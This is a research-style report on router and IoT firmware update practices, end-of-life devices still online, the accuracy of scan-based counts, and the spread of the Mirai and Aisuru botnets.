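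An abandoned app doesn't always mean an abandoned device. Twelve of the abandoned apps had more than 100 million installs each, and their makers had mostly replaced them with other apps or products. About a third of the apps that the team checked by hand didn't control a smart device. Still, of 37,783 companion apps in a dataset that other researchers had compiled about four years earlier, only 14 percent were still available and receiving updates. If makers rely on the app to announce or install firmware updates, an owner whose app is gone may never get them, even while the device is still supported.

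### What new firmware contains

Installing the newest firmware doesn't remove every known flaw, because makers often build it from old software components. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE has audited home routers twice. *Home Router Security Report 2020* (Weidenbach and vom Dorp, 2020) covered 127 models from seven makers that sell in Europe, and *Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022) covered 122 models.

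Makers became quicker to release updates between the two audits. In 2020, the latest firmware was more than a year old on average, and one router had gone over five years without an update. By March 2022, 95 of the 122 routers had received an update within the past year, and none had gone three years without one. A router selling for less than €30 had received an update six days before the team collected its data, so a low price doesn't rule out regular updates.

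The firmware's contents improved less. More than 70 percent of the Linux kernels, the core of a router's operating system, had passed their own end of life. About a tenth of the routers had a weak built-in password that the team could crack. The sample probably makes routers look better than they are, because it left out models that had reached EoL. The team tried to include routers that internet providers supply but couldn't obtain their firmware in time.

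Newly released firmware can contain flaws that became public years ago, because it often includes old third-party software. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) compared the third-party components in firmware with the newest versions available when the maker released it. On average, the components were 1,948 days behind, or more than five years, and at several makers routers were further behind than cameras. *AutoFirm* (2024) found that 80 percent of the reused software libraries it tracked took more than two years to reach a newer version.

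There is little sign that newer cameras are better. *Time Will Tell* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) used a European consumer association's test results for 428 cameras, printers and speakers, and found no trend in the security and privacy ratings of cameras released between 2016 and 2024. The ratings were fairly high throughout, averaging 7.9 out of 10, so the lack of improvement partly reflects makers who started well and stayed there. More worryingly, some manufacturers included update support in one model, dropped it from a later one and then brought it back, so replacing an old camera helps only if the new one gets fixes.

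### From a released fix to a protected router

Once a manufacturer writes a good fix, the first delay is the wait for the next firmware release. *HADES-IoT* (2019) checked 15 devices from D-Link, TP-Link and ASUS and found an average of more than five months between releases. That sample is small and old, and manufacturers can publish urgent fixes sooner. Some manufacturers offer no downloads. *Superspreaders* (2021) identified 70 manufacturers whose devices had Mirai malware infections, and only 53 percent of those manufacturers had firmware or software downloads on their websites.

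The owner then has to find out about the update. A maker can email only registered customers, and an app notification reaches only people who still have the app. Someone who bought the router second-hand may get neither.

To update a router manually, the owner has to identify the exact model, find the right firmware file, log in to the router and load the file. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015) compares this with the much easier task of changing a password. An earlier study of devices that still had their factory passwords found that 96 percent of them were unchanged after four months, and few owners could be expected to update firmware any faster.

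The router usually has to restart to run the new firmware, which cuts off the household's internet for a few minutes. Some people put this off or turn off automatic updates. Research that Kang and colleagues cite suggests this is often a reasonable response to an earlier update that went badly.

Finally, someone needs to check that the fix worked. The security firms Forescout and Finite State audited industrial routers and found that some makers had repaired flaws without changing the version number of the affected component. As All About Industries points out, users then can't tell what is vulnerable. A fix can also fail. TheSecNews, a minor news site, describes a built-in router login that a researcher reported as a flaw to Poland's computer emergency team in June 2025. The manufacturer and several internet providers distributed new firmware, but in January 2026 the researcher found that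 the login was still there under another name. The source is weak, but if it is right, every customer who received that update remained vulnerable while appearing to be up to date.

#### Who installs the update

Automatic updating removes most of these steps for the owner. According to Krebs on Security (2025), most brands of mesh router now require the buyer to register online, which sets up automatic updates, and Belkin and Linksys steer buyers of their cheaper routers towards a similar setup. This change is recent, so many older routers still in use don't update automatically. Automatic updates also stop when the support period ends, and an owner who has never had to think about updates is unlikely to notice.

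When an internet provider manages its customers' routers, it can update hundreds of thousands of them with one decision, including those whose owners never registered them. The provider also knows where to send a replacement. But customers have to wait for the provider to distribute the manufacturer's fix, and a mistake affects all of them at once, as in the Polish case. Outsiders have trouble checking how well providers manage these updates, as the Fraunhofer team found.

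Manual updating is the least reliable of the three because it depends on the owner at every step. Direct comparisons on similar routers are scarce, so it is hard to say how much less reliable it is.

### How quickly a vulnerable version disappears

The best way to measure updating is to scan the same kind of device repeatedly after a fix comes out and count how many still run an older version. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) did this for five flaws in Ollama, a program that lets people run AI models on their own computers. The method works there because an Ollama server reports its version to anyone who queries it. But *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) warns that version information for routers and cameras is often missing or ambiguous from outside, so a scan can label a safe device vulnerable or miss a vulnerable one. The clearest data on how quickly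 updates are installed therefore comes from other kinds of software.

Even professionals have long been slow to install patches. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies of the problem. In 2002, more than two thirds of affected servers were still vulnerable two weeks after researchers disclosed serious flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, became public in 2014, a team contacted the operators of vulnerable servers directly, which raised patching by about half.

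*Who's left behind?* (Rula, Richter and colleagues, 2020) examines the applications that people use to fetch web content. On some platforms, up to 25 percent of requests came from versions more than 100 days out of date, and 16 percent from versions more than 300 days out of date. These figures roughly imply that use of an old version fell by about 34 percent a month for the first 100 days, but by only 6 or 7 percent a month for the next 200.

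This fast drop followed by a long plateau is the usual shape. It appears because the population is a mixture. Some devices update automatically or have attentive owners, and these leave the vulnerable group within weeks. The rest have owners who will never install the fix, so they leave only when someone unplugs them. If a share *u* of the devices will eventually update, a fraction *h* of those remain un-updated after each month, and owners retire a share *r* of all devices each year, then the share of the original devices still vulnerable and in use after *t* months is

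(*u* × *h*^*t* + 1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)^(*t*/12)

Suppose half of all routers will eventually update, and each month half of those that haven't yet done so install the update. Suppose also that owners retire 14 percent of all routers each year, in line with an average use time of seven years. The updating figures are made up to illustrate the effect.

| Time since the fix | Original routers still vulnerable and in use |
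|---|---|
| 1 month | 74% |
| 3 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 47% |
| 1 year | 43% |
| 2 years | 37% |

Updates account for nearly all of the decline in vulnerable routers in the first three months. After six months, the number falls at almost exactly the rate at which routers are retired. A measurement taken soon after a fix can therefore make updating look far more effective than it will be in the end. Faster updating makes little difference to the later figures, which depend on how many routers never update.

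For some routers, the share left unpatched levels off at a very high level. SecurityBrief UK reports on an investigation that found tens of thousands of Australian network devices with outdated firmware reachable from the internet. Researchers could confirm patches for flaws discovered since 2019 on fewer than 10 percent of the exposed devices. The true share may be higher, because a device whose firmware version they couldn't read would not count as patched. The report covers routers that connect industrial and other equipment, so home routers with automatic updates should do better.

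*Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) examined the software that smart home devices use to connect to the internet. Devices that identified themselves as using cURL, a common data transfer tool, had a 50 percent chance of running a version at least 14 releases behind and 14 months old. Three devices used versions more than 90 releases behind and about 12 years old. These figures don't distinguish between devices whose owners ignored an update and devices whose makers never supplied one.

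### What owners say they would do

*Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices* (Haney and Furman, 2022) reports an April 2021 survey of 412 American adults who managed their own smart home devices. Haney and Furman work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The survey covered security devices such as cameras and door locks, as well as voice assistants, thermostats, sensors and lighting, but not routers.

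Ninety percent of people with security devices agreed that updating them was important, but only 46 percent were concerned that the manufacturer would eventually stop supporting them. When respondents were asked what would worry them if support ended, more people in every category chose the device breaking down than the loss of security fixes.

Among participants with security devices, 39 percent said they would replace them as soon as possible if support ended. For most other kinds of device, the most common answer was to replace it eventually. Between 11 and 20 percent, depending on the device, said they would do nothing. These answers probably overstate how many people would replace their devices. In the European survey, few people had given up a device because its updates ended. The American participants also had to manage devices from at least two of the five categories to take part,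 so they were more involved with their equipment than most people.

Some of the gap may come from owners not knowing that support has ended. Most participants wanted to be told: 45 percent preferred an email, 31 percent a message in the device's app and 19 percent a letter, while only 6 percent didn't want to hear about it. But participants had nine smart devices on average, and it is hard to keep track of nine end dates, especially when most product pages don't give one.

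### What updates can solve and what needs removal

Updates can protect a supported device if the maker replaces the vulnerable parts. Installing them automatically can protect devices within weeks, without anyone buying new equipment. If unpatched but supported devices are the larger part of the problem, as Geller's article suggested, automatic installation would be the quickest gain available.

After the EoL date, the maker normally releases no more updates. It can still patch a severe flaw, and a skilled owner can install replacement firmware, but most households can only unplug the device. The share of a router's life spent without updates depends mainly on how long the maker supports it. If someone buys a router a year after its release and keeps it for seven years, four years of support from release would cover three of those seven years, or 43 percent. Eight years of support would cover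 all seven.

Longer support would therefore help some routers as much as better installation of updates would, but it has to begin before the maker disbands the team and loses access to the chip company's code. Even installing every update would not help the models already past that point.

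## How many unsupported devices are online and open to attack

Two research teams have counted unsupported routers and cameras on the public internet, and both found about two million. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang et al.) counted 2.17 million in May 2021. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath et al., Arizona State University, 2026) counted 1.88 million in spring 2025 that were also vulnerable to a published attack. Both teams relied on ZoomEye, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices that keeps many outdated records, so the real number on the public internet could be less than half of what they counted. Both also missed devices behind home routers, so the total number of unsupported devices is probably much higher.

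### How a scan recognises a model

A scanner sends a short connection request to one internet address after another. If something replies, the scanner opens a full connection, identifies the type of service and saves the text it returns. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Censys, a US company that runs one of these search engines. The company's software compares the saved text with just over 10,000 known patterns, or fingerprints. A fingerprint can be as simple as a model number in the title of a login page.

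A loose fingerprint can greatly inflate a count. Shodan, another US search engine, identified one type of industrial controller by looking for replies that contained the words "operating" and "system", which ordinary web servers often send too. Shodan listed 216,000 of these controllers, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600. Counts can also be too low. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* explains that an owner may turn off the identifying text, or equipment along the route may change it. The scanner then detects a device but can't identify it.

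Some search engines also label devices with the known vulnerabilities they seem to have. In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) checked these labels by sending harmless test requests to 104,930 internet services listed by Shodan. They judged 95 percent of the labels that Shodan inferred from version information to be false. Labels based on Shodan's own test requests were mostly right, but Shodan missed many other vulnerable systems. The check covered 37 vulnerabilities, including some in office software such as Microsoft Exchange, so the error rate for routers may differ.

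Both teams that counted unsupported devices used ZoomEye only to find the number of devices of each model, and they worked out separately which models were vulnerable. Not using such labels avoids one large source of error, but this method assumes that every device of a vulnerable model is vulnerable.

### Why search engines disagree

Wang and colleagues looked up one D-Link camera model, the DCS-5009L, in three search engines. BinaryEdge listed 84, Shodan 213 and ZoomEye 8,486. When the team checked 500 random ZoomEye addresses, 118 still led to that camera, which suggests that about 2,000 of the 8,486 records were correct. Of Shodan's 213 records, 118 were correct. The team chose ZoomEye because it found the most real cameras, although it also had the most wrong records. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Vulnerability of Deployed IoT Devices* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2020) also reported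 "massive differences" among five search engines.

Many of the wrong records are out of date. An internet provider may give a home router a new address from time to time. If the search engine finds the router at its new address and keeps the old record, it counts the router twice. Deleting old records quickly solves this but also removes devices that are only briefly offline, so each company has to choose between counting some devices twice and missing others.

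Durumeric and colleagues measured the effect by looking up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and then scanning every service the engines listed at those addresses. A service is something that answers connections, such as a login page, and one device can run several.

| Search engine | Services listed | Share still online | Current services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
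| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

The researchers work for Censys, so they had an interest in their own product ranking first. Wang's team had no such interest, and its checks also found many outdated records in ZoomEye. ZoomEye listed 39,274 devices for ten D-Link models, and the team's samples imply that about 17,100 of them, or 44 percent, were real, compared with 10 percent in the table. The two rates may differ because the teams checked on different dates or looked at different kinds of service.

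### Devices that scans can't see

A device that connects out to its maker's servers and accepts no incoming connections never appears in a scan. For example, Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, has a public dashboard of smart devices. Hank (2024), writing on a mailing list for European network operators, could not find a single Ring doorbell on it, although millions are in use.

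Tay and colleagues expect that most home devices are hidden behind a router or not connected at all, and they call their own count of active devices a likely "vast understatement". The undercount is smaller for attacks that spread by scanning the internet, because attackers' scans find the same devices as the search engine's. A rule on replacing old equipment would also have to reach owners whose devices no scan can find, so the count understates the rule's scope by more.

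### The 2021 baseline

Wang and colleagues collected the names of 894 unsupported models from lists published by D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. They queried ZoomEye about once a week from 23 June 2020 to 10 May 2021, beginning with 287 D-Link models and adding the rest in November.

In the last week, ZoomEye listed 2,166,088 active devices from only 159 of the 894 models. They included 1,108,846 routers and 983,833 cameras, and nearly all the cameras were from D-Link. The United States had the most devices, followed by Brazil and Pakistan.

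The team found that 293,478 of these devices, from 73 models, were more than five years past their EoL date. The D-Link DSL-2640B router, which D-Link stopped supporting in May 2013, accounted for 125,907 of them, or 43 percent. The true share of such old devices in the total is probably higher, because TP-Link published no EoL dates and its routers could not be included in this count.

The team tried to remove outdated records by contacting each address it downloaded. But ZoomEye supplied at most 10,000 detailed records, so the figures for the most common models probably come largely from the search engine's own totals. A reply also shows only that some device is at the address, and it may not be the one in the record. If 44 percent of all the records were correct, as in the check of ten models, the total would be about 940,000. The rate for individual models ranged from 24 to 70 percent,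 which would put the total between 0.5 and 1.5 million.

#### Why the total didn't fall

The number of unsupported devices stayed about the same while the list of models was fixed, and jumped when the team added more models. Wang and colleagues suggest that continued sales were one reason the number didn't shrink as owners replaced their devices. They found 40 of D-Link's unsupported models still on sale on Amazon.

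The observation period was too short to reveal much about retirement. At a retirement rate of 14 percent a year, the count would have fallen by only 7 percent in the six months after the team completed its list. New sales or outdated records of devices that owners had already unplugged could have offset such a small drop. The stable total does rule out a rapid disappearance of visible devices after support ends, unless outdated records hid it.

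### The 2025 count

Tay and colleagues tested firmware directly instead of relying on lists of known vulnerabilities. They collected 9,156 firmware versions from eight makers and tried to run them in an emulator, a program that imitates a device's hardware on an ordinary computer. This worked for 3,569 versions, and they tried 54 published attacks on each. They then looked up the vulnerable models in ZoomEye once a week for four weeks in April and May 2025 and averaged the results.

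At least one attack worked on 312 of the 566 router and camera models. On 181 models, the newest firmware was still vulnerable to an attack that the maker had never acknowledged as affecting that model. ZoomEye listed 1.04 million devices of those 181 models. By support status, 1.88 million vulnerable devices were unsupported and about 60,800 were supported, a ratio of 31 to 1.

| | Wang and colleagues | Tay and colleagues |
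|---|---|---|
| Date of the count | May 2021 | April and May 2025 |
| Models examined | 894, all unsupported | 566, supported and unsupported |
| Makers | 3 | 8 |
| Test for vulnerability | Public records and makers' patches | Attacks on emulated firmware |
| Unsupported devices online | 2.17 million | Not counted separately |
| Unsupported and vulnerable devices online | 1.17 million, D-Link only | 1.88 million |

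These figures don't form a trend. About 0.9 million of the devices in the 2021 count were made by TP-Link and Netgear, mostly by TP-Link. In the later study, none of the attacks worked on any of the 34 TP-Link models, so the 1.88 million includes no TP-Link devices. This is weak evidence that TP-Link routers are safe, because only two of the 54 attacks targeted TP-Link equipment.

*TORCHLIGHT* (2025) gives a third, much larger estimate. It searched Fofa for devices affected by a set of vulnerabilities and found about 12.71 million, including routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. In the Censys comparison, however, only about 13 percent of Fofa's listings remained after old and duplicate entries were removed. If the same share applied here, about 1.7 million devices would remain. Many of those devices may still have support.

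### Testing the 2025 figures

The ratio of 31 to 1 reflects the sample more than routers in general. Tay and colleagues built on firmware collections from earlier research, and most of their attacks were more than four years old. An attack written for a router from 2015 is unlikely to work on one designed in 2024, while a newer router may have flaws that none of the 54 attacks would reveal. Of the 312 vulnerable models, 279 were unsupported, but the team tested firmware and couldn't see which version each household was running. The ratio is therefore compatible with the suggestion that most of the risk comes from supported devices whose owners haven't installed updates.

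Some of the attacks counted as successful were also false positives. The team rechecked 60 of its 422 newly found combinations of device and attack by hand, and 13 were false positives. The paper reports a rate of 18.3 percent, but 13 out of 60 is 21.7 percent. Nine of the 13 were real crashes caused by a different flaw, so those devices were not necessarily safe. If the same share of the 1.04 million devices were false positives, about 0.8 million would remain.

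The number of devices per model is a more serious problem. Tay and colleagues report more than 150,000 active D-Link DIR-632 routers, which would be about a seventh of the 1.04 million. When Wang's team looked up the same router about four years earlier, ZoomEye listed 2,317, and only 35 percent of a sample were real. D-Link had already stopped supporting the DIR-632 by then, so sales can't plausibly explain a 65-fold increase. ZoomEye may have changed its fingerprint and started to include other devices.

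The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million for that total. Four weekly queries to one search engine can show how much the results vary from week to week, but not how many of the records are wrong. If 44 percent of the records were correct, about 460,000 devices would remain, and if 10 percent were, about 100,000 would, both well below the interval.

### Flaws found after support ends

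Researchers find most of the known flaws in old devices after the makers stop fixing them. Wang and colleagues collected 294 vulnerabilities in unsupported D-Link models, and 182 of them (62 percent) became public after the model's EoL date. D-Link ended support for its DIR-600 router in December 2010, for example, and people found 16 vulnerabilities in it between 2013 and 2019. In the later study, 328 of 467 combinations of device and attack (70 percent) dated from after the end of support.

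Part of the reason is that an old model spends more years without support than with it, which leaves more time for people to find flaws. Tay and colleagues found that the rate of new discoveries falls about three to four years after the EoL date. Discoveries don't stop completely. *TORCHLIGHT* describes a flaw in the Netgear DG834Gv5 router that has a 2024 entry in the public vulnerability database. The router had been unsupported since 2011, and about 6,000 were still exposed.

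By May 2021, only 125 of the 433 unsupported D-Link models had a known vulnerability, but they made up 92 percent of the unsupported D-Link devices online because common models tend to have known flaws. Among D-Link's routers, 67 percent of the active models had known vulnerabilities, and these accounted for 91 percent of the devices. Researchers may look harder at popular models, so some of the other models may be vulnerable too.

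Attackers exploit these flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found in *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) that 42.5 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 affected devices that had reached end of life or probably had. Among the vulnerabilities that botnets exploited, the share was 65 percent. These percentages don't show how many old routers attackers took over, because they count flaws rather than devices.

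#### Fixes that arrive late

Makers sometimes release fixes after support ends, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues examined six vulnerabilities that D-Link had issued fixes for after the EoL date. Counting each vulnerability once for every model it affected gives 97 cases, and the fixes worked in 28 of them. For one vulnerability, D-Link issued patches for all 21 affected models, but attackers could bypass the patch on 17.

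To see what a customer would experience, the team also ordered a DIR-818LW router on Amazon in 2020, three years after D-Link had ended support for it. The router came with firmware from early 2014. D-Link's website offered six firmware versions, but the newest two would not install, and one of these was identical to a file for a different hardware version of the router. The newest version that did install had six known vulnerabilities. The official entries for those vulnerabilities did not mention the DIR-818LW, so an owner who looked up the model would not have found them there.

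#### Whether end-of-life policy is to blame

Tay and colleagues argue that the end of support is not the root cause. By their count, 139 of the 312 vulnerable models still had support when the attack became public, and these models accounted for 1.16 million devices online. The makers of 109 of those models neither disclosed the problem nor fixed it.

The paper's estimate of 1.16 million lies outside its stated confidence interval of 1.33 to 1.97 million. The middle of that interval is 1.65 million, which is also the paper's estimate for devices with flaws that became public after support ended, so the interval probably belongs to that estimate. The paper also gives 139 as both the number of models and the number of combinations of device and attack from before the end of support. Both can be right only if each model was open to exactly one such attack, so there may be fewer than 139 models.

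The argument doesn't depend on the exact number, and one of the team's examples supports it well. The public entry for a 2024 vulnerability in ASUS routers listed the RT-AC68U, which ASUS no longer supported. The newer RT-AC58U, which ASUS was still updating, had nearly identical code and the same flaw, but the flaw remained because nobody had reported it in that model. Longer support periods would help in such cases only if makers also checked their other models for the same code.

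Still, EoL dates strongly affect which devices get fixes. Among the flaws that makers disclosed, 47 of the 54 fixes were for supported devices, while 39 of the 53 cases without a fix were on unsupported devices. Many flaws go unfixed while a model has support because makers pay them too little attention, and after the EoL date anyone is unlikely to fix them.

### Unsupported systems inside companies

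Companies can list the devices on their own networks, including those that outside scans can't reach. runZero, which sells software for this, analysed about 8 million devices at a few hundred of its US business customers from July to September 2025. runZero's *Undead by Design* reports that 8.56 percent ran an operating system whose maker had ended active support, and 5 percent were past the last date for security fixes. The 5 percent figure is the better comparison for EoL routers, since makers may still fix serious flaws in devices that have lost only active support.

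The rate varied by industry, from about 1 percent in specialised retail to 9 percent among manufacturers of wood, paper and chemicals. The overall rate may be too low, because runZero counted a system as supported when it couldn't find an end date. Firms that pay for such software may also maintain their equipment better than other firms do. But runZero has a commercial reason to present old systems as a serious problem.

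Other companies' figures differ widely. *2025 Report Exposes Widespread Device Security Risks* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) found that 8 percent of Windows systems and 26 percent of Linux systems were running unsupported versions. Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products, drew its data from 27 million devices at 1,803 business customers. Neither company studied homes or reported a separate rate for routers, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the share of home routers that are unsupported.

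runZero's data do show how suddenly one EoL date can change the total. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, and runZero projected that the share of devices without security fixes would triple, from 5 to about 16 percent. Forescout's *The Riskiest Devices of 2026* (2026) confirms that the share of outdated Windows systems rose across industries after that date, although firms could sign up for extended updates. When a popular router model reaches its EoL date, most of its owners have no IT department to plan a replacement.

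### From visible devices to all unsupported devices

Even under the harshest correction, in which only one in ten ZoomEye records is correct, about 217,000 unsupported devices from three makers would have been online in 2021, and the 2025 sample would have included about 188,000 vulnerable devices. Both studies also left out many makers, including Huawei and Cisco in Wang's study.

Tests that owners run on their own connections support the finding that unsupported devices are in use, because these tests don't rely on records that may be outdated. The service in *Am I Infected?* could identify only 106 models, and 42 of them were unsupported.

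The scans don't show what share of all routers is unsupported, because nobody knows how many routers the scans miss. Support periods and use times allow a rough estimate instead. A router with four years of support from its release, bought a year later and kept for seven years, gets no updates for four of those seven years, or 57 percent of the time. In a steady market, 57 percent of such routers would therefore be unsupported at any time. A country with ten million of them would have 5.7 million unsupported routers, more than either team found in the whole world. The estimate is reliable only if the assumed support period is accurate.

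Internet scans also can't measure the retirement rate. Researchers would have to follow individual devices until they disappeared, but a home router that is still in use can disappear from a scan because its address changed, its owner turned off remote access or the provider began to block the scanner. Internet providers can measure retirement better because they can see which equipment their customers connect and when it changes.

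## Mirai and its successors since 2016

Researchers can also observe the same devices through botnets, because infected devices often scan for others to infect. Mirai, the best-studied example, is malware that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016, which attackers used to knock websites offline. Its creators released the source code on 30 September 2016, and criminals have built new botnets from it since.

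### How Mirai spread

A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted logins over Telnet. When it found one, it tried several factory username and password combinations from a built-in list. If one worked, it reported the device to the operator's server, and another program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then started scanning too. Mirai didn't need a flaw in the firmware, so even a new camera with the latest updates was at risk if it still had its factory password and accepted logins from the internet.

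Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. But the password stayed the same and thousands of other infected devices were still scanning, so the device could be infected again. Reinfection is still a problem with recent botnets. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that a cleaned device generally gets compromised again within minutes of being plugged back in.

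### Measuring the botnet

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai from July 2016 to February 2017, mainly with a network telescope that recorded every attempt to contact a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai's scans were easy to pick out because the malware put the target's address in a packet field that normally holds a random number. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion such packets, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

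Those packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but home devices' addresses change, so the team counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour. By that measure, the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices. Counting addresses would have overstated the peak by a factor of about 90.

| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First minute, 1 August 2016 | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
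| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| Late February 2017 | 100,000 |

The team matched the infected addresses with Censys scans to find out what the devices were, but could identify only 31.5 percent of the replies. Most of the identifiable devices were cameras, video recorders and home routers, and the mix varied with the type of service that replied. Cameras and recorders made up 36.8 percent of replies from encrypted web pages, while routers made up 49.5 percent of replies from file-transfer services. These figures can't be combined into one reliable split. The most common makers included Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco, so well-known brands were affected too.

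Antonakakis and colleagues did not report how many of the infected devices had reached end of life. They did warn that hundreds of thousands of devices could lose support while still in use, and that the risk would grow unless someone took them offline.

### Why infections fell

The peak in November 2016 came from a new version of Mirai that exploited a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. It infected many routers in Europe and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers automatically and soon patched them. By 10 December, the European networks that had suddenly ranked among the most infected had dropped back down.

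Mirai infections fell from about 300,000 to 100,000 by late February. Antonakakis and colleagues found that three networks accounted for 30 percent of the decline, which led them to suggest that some operators had taken action. Telefónica Colombia had 38,589 fewer infected devices than in September, a fall of 98.5 percent. Infections fell by 90.2 percent at VNPT in Vietnam and by 80.2 percent at the Latin American provider Claro.

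Owners replacing their devices could explain very little of this fall in infections. At a retirement rate of 14 percent a year, only about 6 percent of devices would have left service in five months. If the operators mainly blocked the malware's traffic, many devices would have kept their factory passwords and remained vulnerable. A fall in infections is therefore poor evidence that fewer devices are vulnerable.

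Competition between versions of Mirai mostly changed who controlled the devices. After the code became public, the team identified 33 groups of control servers. The original botnet dominated until early October, but newer ones had overtaken it by the middle of the month. Each version tried to remove its rivals from the devices it infected. A device that changed operators stayed in the team's count if the new version scanned in the same recognisable way. Devices infected by a version with a rewritten scanner would have dropped out of the count, which may explain part of the decline.

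### From factory passwords to known flaws

Mirai's successors added attacks on flaws in specific models, so changing the factory password was no longer enough to protect a device. In 2025, Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code, was still using some flaws that were more than a decade old. *The Most Powerful Ever?*, a report by the Chinese security company XLab, lists 14 of the flaws Aisuru was using that year. Of the nine with a public vulnerability number that includes a year, three date from 2013, one from 2017 and five from 2022 to 2024. The affected equipment includes a D-Link camera, a Linksys home router and several brands of video recorder.

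The range is even wider for Evooo1Bot, which reuses Mirai's code for flooding websites and has been attacking devices since July 2026. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a Japanese version of a report by the security company Fortinet, lists ten flaws dated from 2007 to 2025, including one from 2016 in Netgear routers and two from 2025 in D-Link routers. An operator has little reason to remove an old attack from the software, because trying it takes almost no effort and may still find a few vulnerable devices.

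*The Industrialization of Botnets*, by Verma, Patel and Dulude, found that botnets now exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found a Mirai-based campaign that has exploited recent flaws, including one in a Tenda router, since at least December 2025. Attackers can therefore take over even a supported router if its maker needs a week to write a fix.

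#### Old models that attackers still use

By May 2024, attackers had begun targeting some older cameras from the Taiwanese maker Edimax, using a flaw together with factory logins to install variants of Mirai. The Center for Internet Security's *Critical Infrastructure Caught in a Botnet* (2025) reports that there was still no patch in August 2025 and that organisations were advised to move to a newer model. Changing the password might have stopped this attack, but it would not have fixed the flaw.

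Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* reports on a much older router. Over seven days, Deutsche Telekom's security team found about 150 addresses on the company's network that had connected to a botnet's control server. It identified about 24 of them (16 percent) as D-Link DIR-600 routers. D-Link ended support for that model in December 2010, according to Wang and colleagues, so attackers were apparently still using it some 15 years later. Part of the malware resembled Mirai, but the team did not find enough evidence to call it a direct descendant.

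The same investigation shows that a restart does little to protect a device that is still vulnerable. A customer handed over an infected Zyxel firewall running the newest firmware available for its model. The malware was in temporary storage, so a restart would have removed it. The team kept the firewall online as a decoy, and attackers repeatedly infected it. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the attackers used four successive sets of servers, and the firewall remained vulnerable throughout.

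Makers can also leave a flaw unfixed by ignoring reports about it. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* describes a zero-day in Cambium's cnPilot routers that an earlier version of Aisuru exploited. XLab reported the flaw to Cambium in June 2024 but received no reply, and Aisuru was still using it in September 2025.

#### How common the old attacks are

Zscaler, a security company, blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai made up 92.9 percent of the distinct malicious files, according to *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026). That figure probably overstates Mirai's share of infected devices, because operators produce many versions of the same malware for different chips. Zscaler's data also come from its customers' networks, where a single campaign can distort the results. For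 example, much of the traffic aimed at Germany, the most targeted country, came from repeated attacks on one chemical manufacturer.

The oldest flaw in Zscaler's data was 13 years old and affected a Linksys router. The researchers thought the traffic targeting it probably came from attackers looking for routers that might still be vulnerable. If so, the traffic shows that attackers consider the search worthwhile, but not how many of those routers are left.

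Ten years after Mirai, botnets still spread through weak passwords. FlyLegit, active since late 2025, uses weak Telnet logins and known flaws, including one from 2018 in home fibre routers. It had about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September 2026, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). It recruits devices in much the same way as Mirai but, unlike Mirai, survives a restart. It is tiny by comparison, and the report doesn't identify it as a descendant.

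### Aisuru: old flaws and a compromised update

XLab first reported on the Aisuru botnet in August 2024. A year later, it controlled about 300,000 devices, roughly as many as Mirai usually did in September 2016. KrebsOnSecurity describes Aisuru's devices as mostly home routers, security cameras and video recorders with outdated firmware, factory settings or both.

Aisuru also grew by infecting routers whose owners had tried to update them. In April 2025, the group behind it broke into a server that supplied firmware updates for Totolink, a maker of low-cost routers. Any Totolink router that tried to update could then download the malware instead. The botnet soon passed 100,000 devices. This account comes from an anonymous source, but XLab found supporting evidence in internet traffic, including a sharp rise in requests for the web address that distributed the malware. Totolink later fixed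 the vulnerability, but the botnet stayed at about 300,000 devices.

In this case, routers that never checked for updates were safer than those that did. Automatic updates are still worthwhile, since they ended the Deutsche Telekom outbreak in 2016. But a rule that requires updates must also cover the security of the servers that deliver them, because one break-in can affect every router that updates from them.

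Aisuru's attacks were far larger than Mirai's. In September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits of traffic per second to the website of security journalist Brian Krebs. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports an attack of 29.7 terabits per second in October 2025, almost 48 times as much. If each botnet used 300,000 devices, the average device sent about two megabits per second in 2016 and about 100 in 2025. The true difference may be smaller, because Aisuru's owners ran other botnets and may have combined them.

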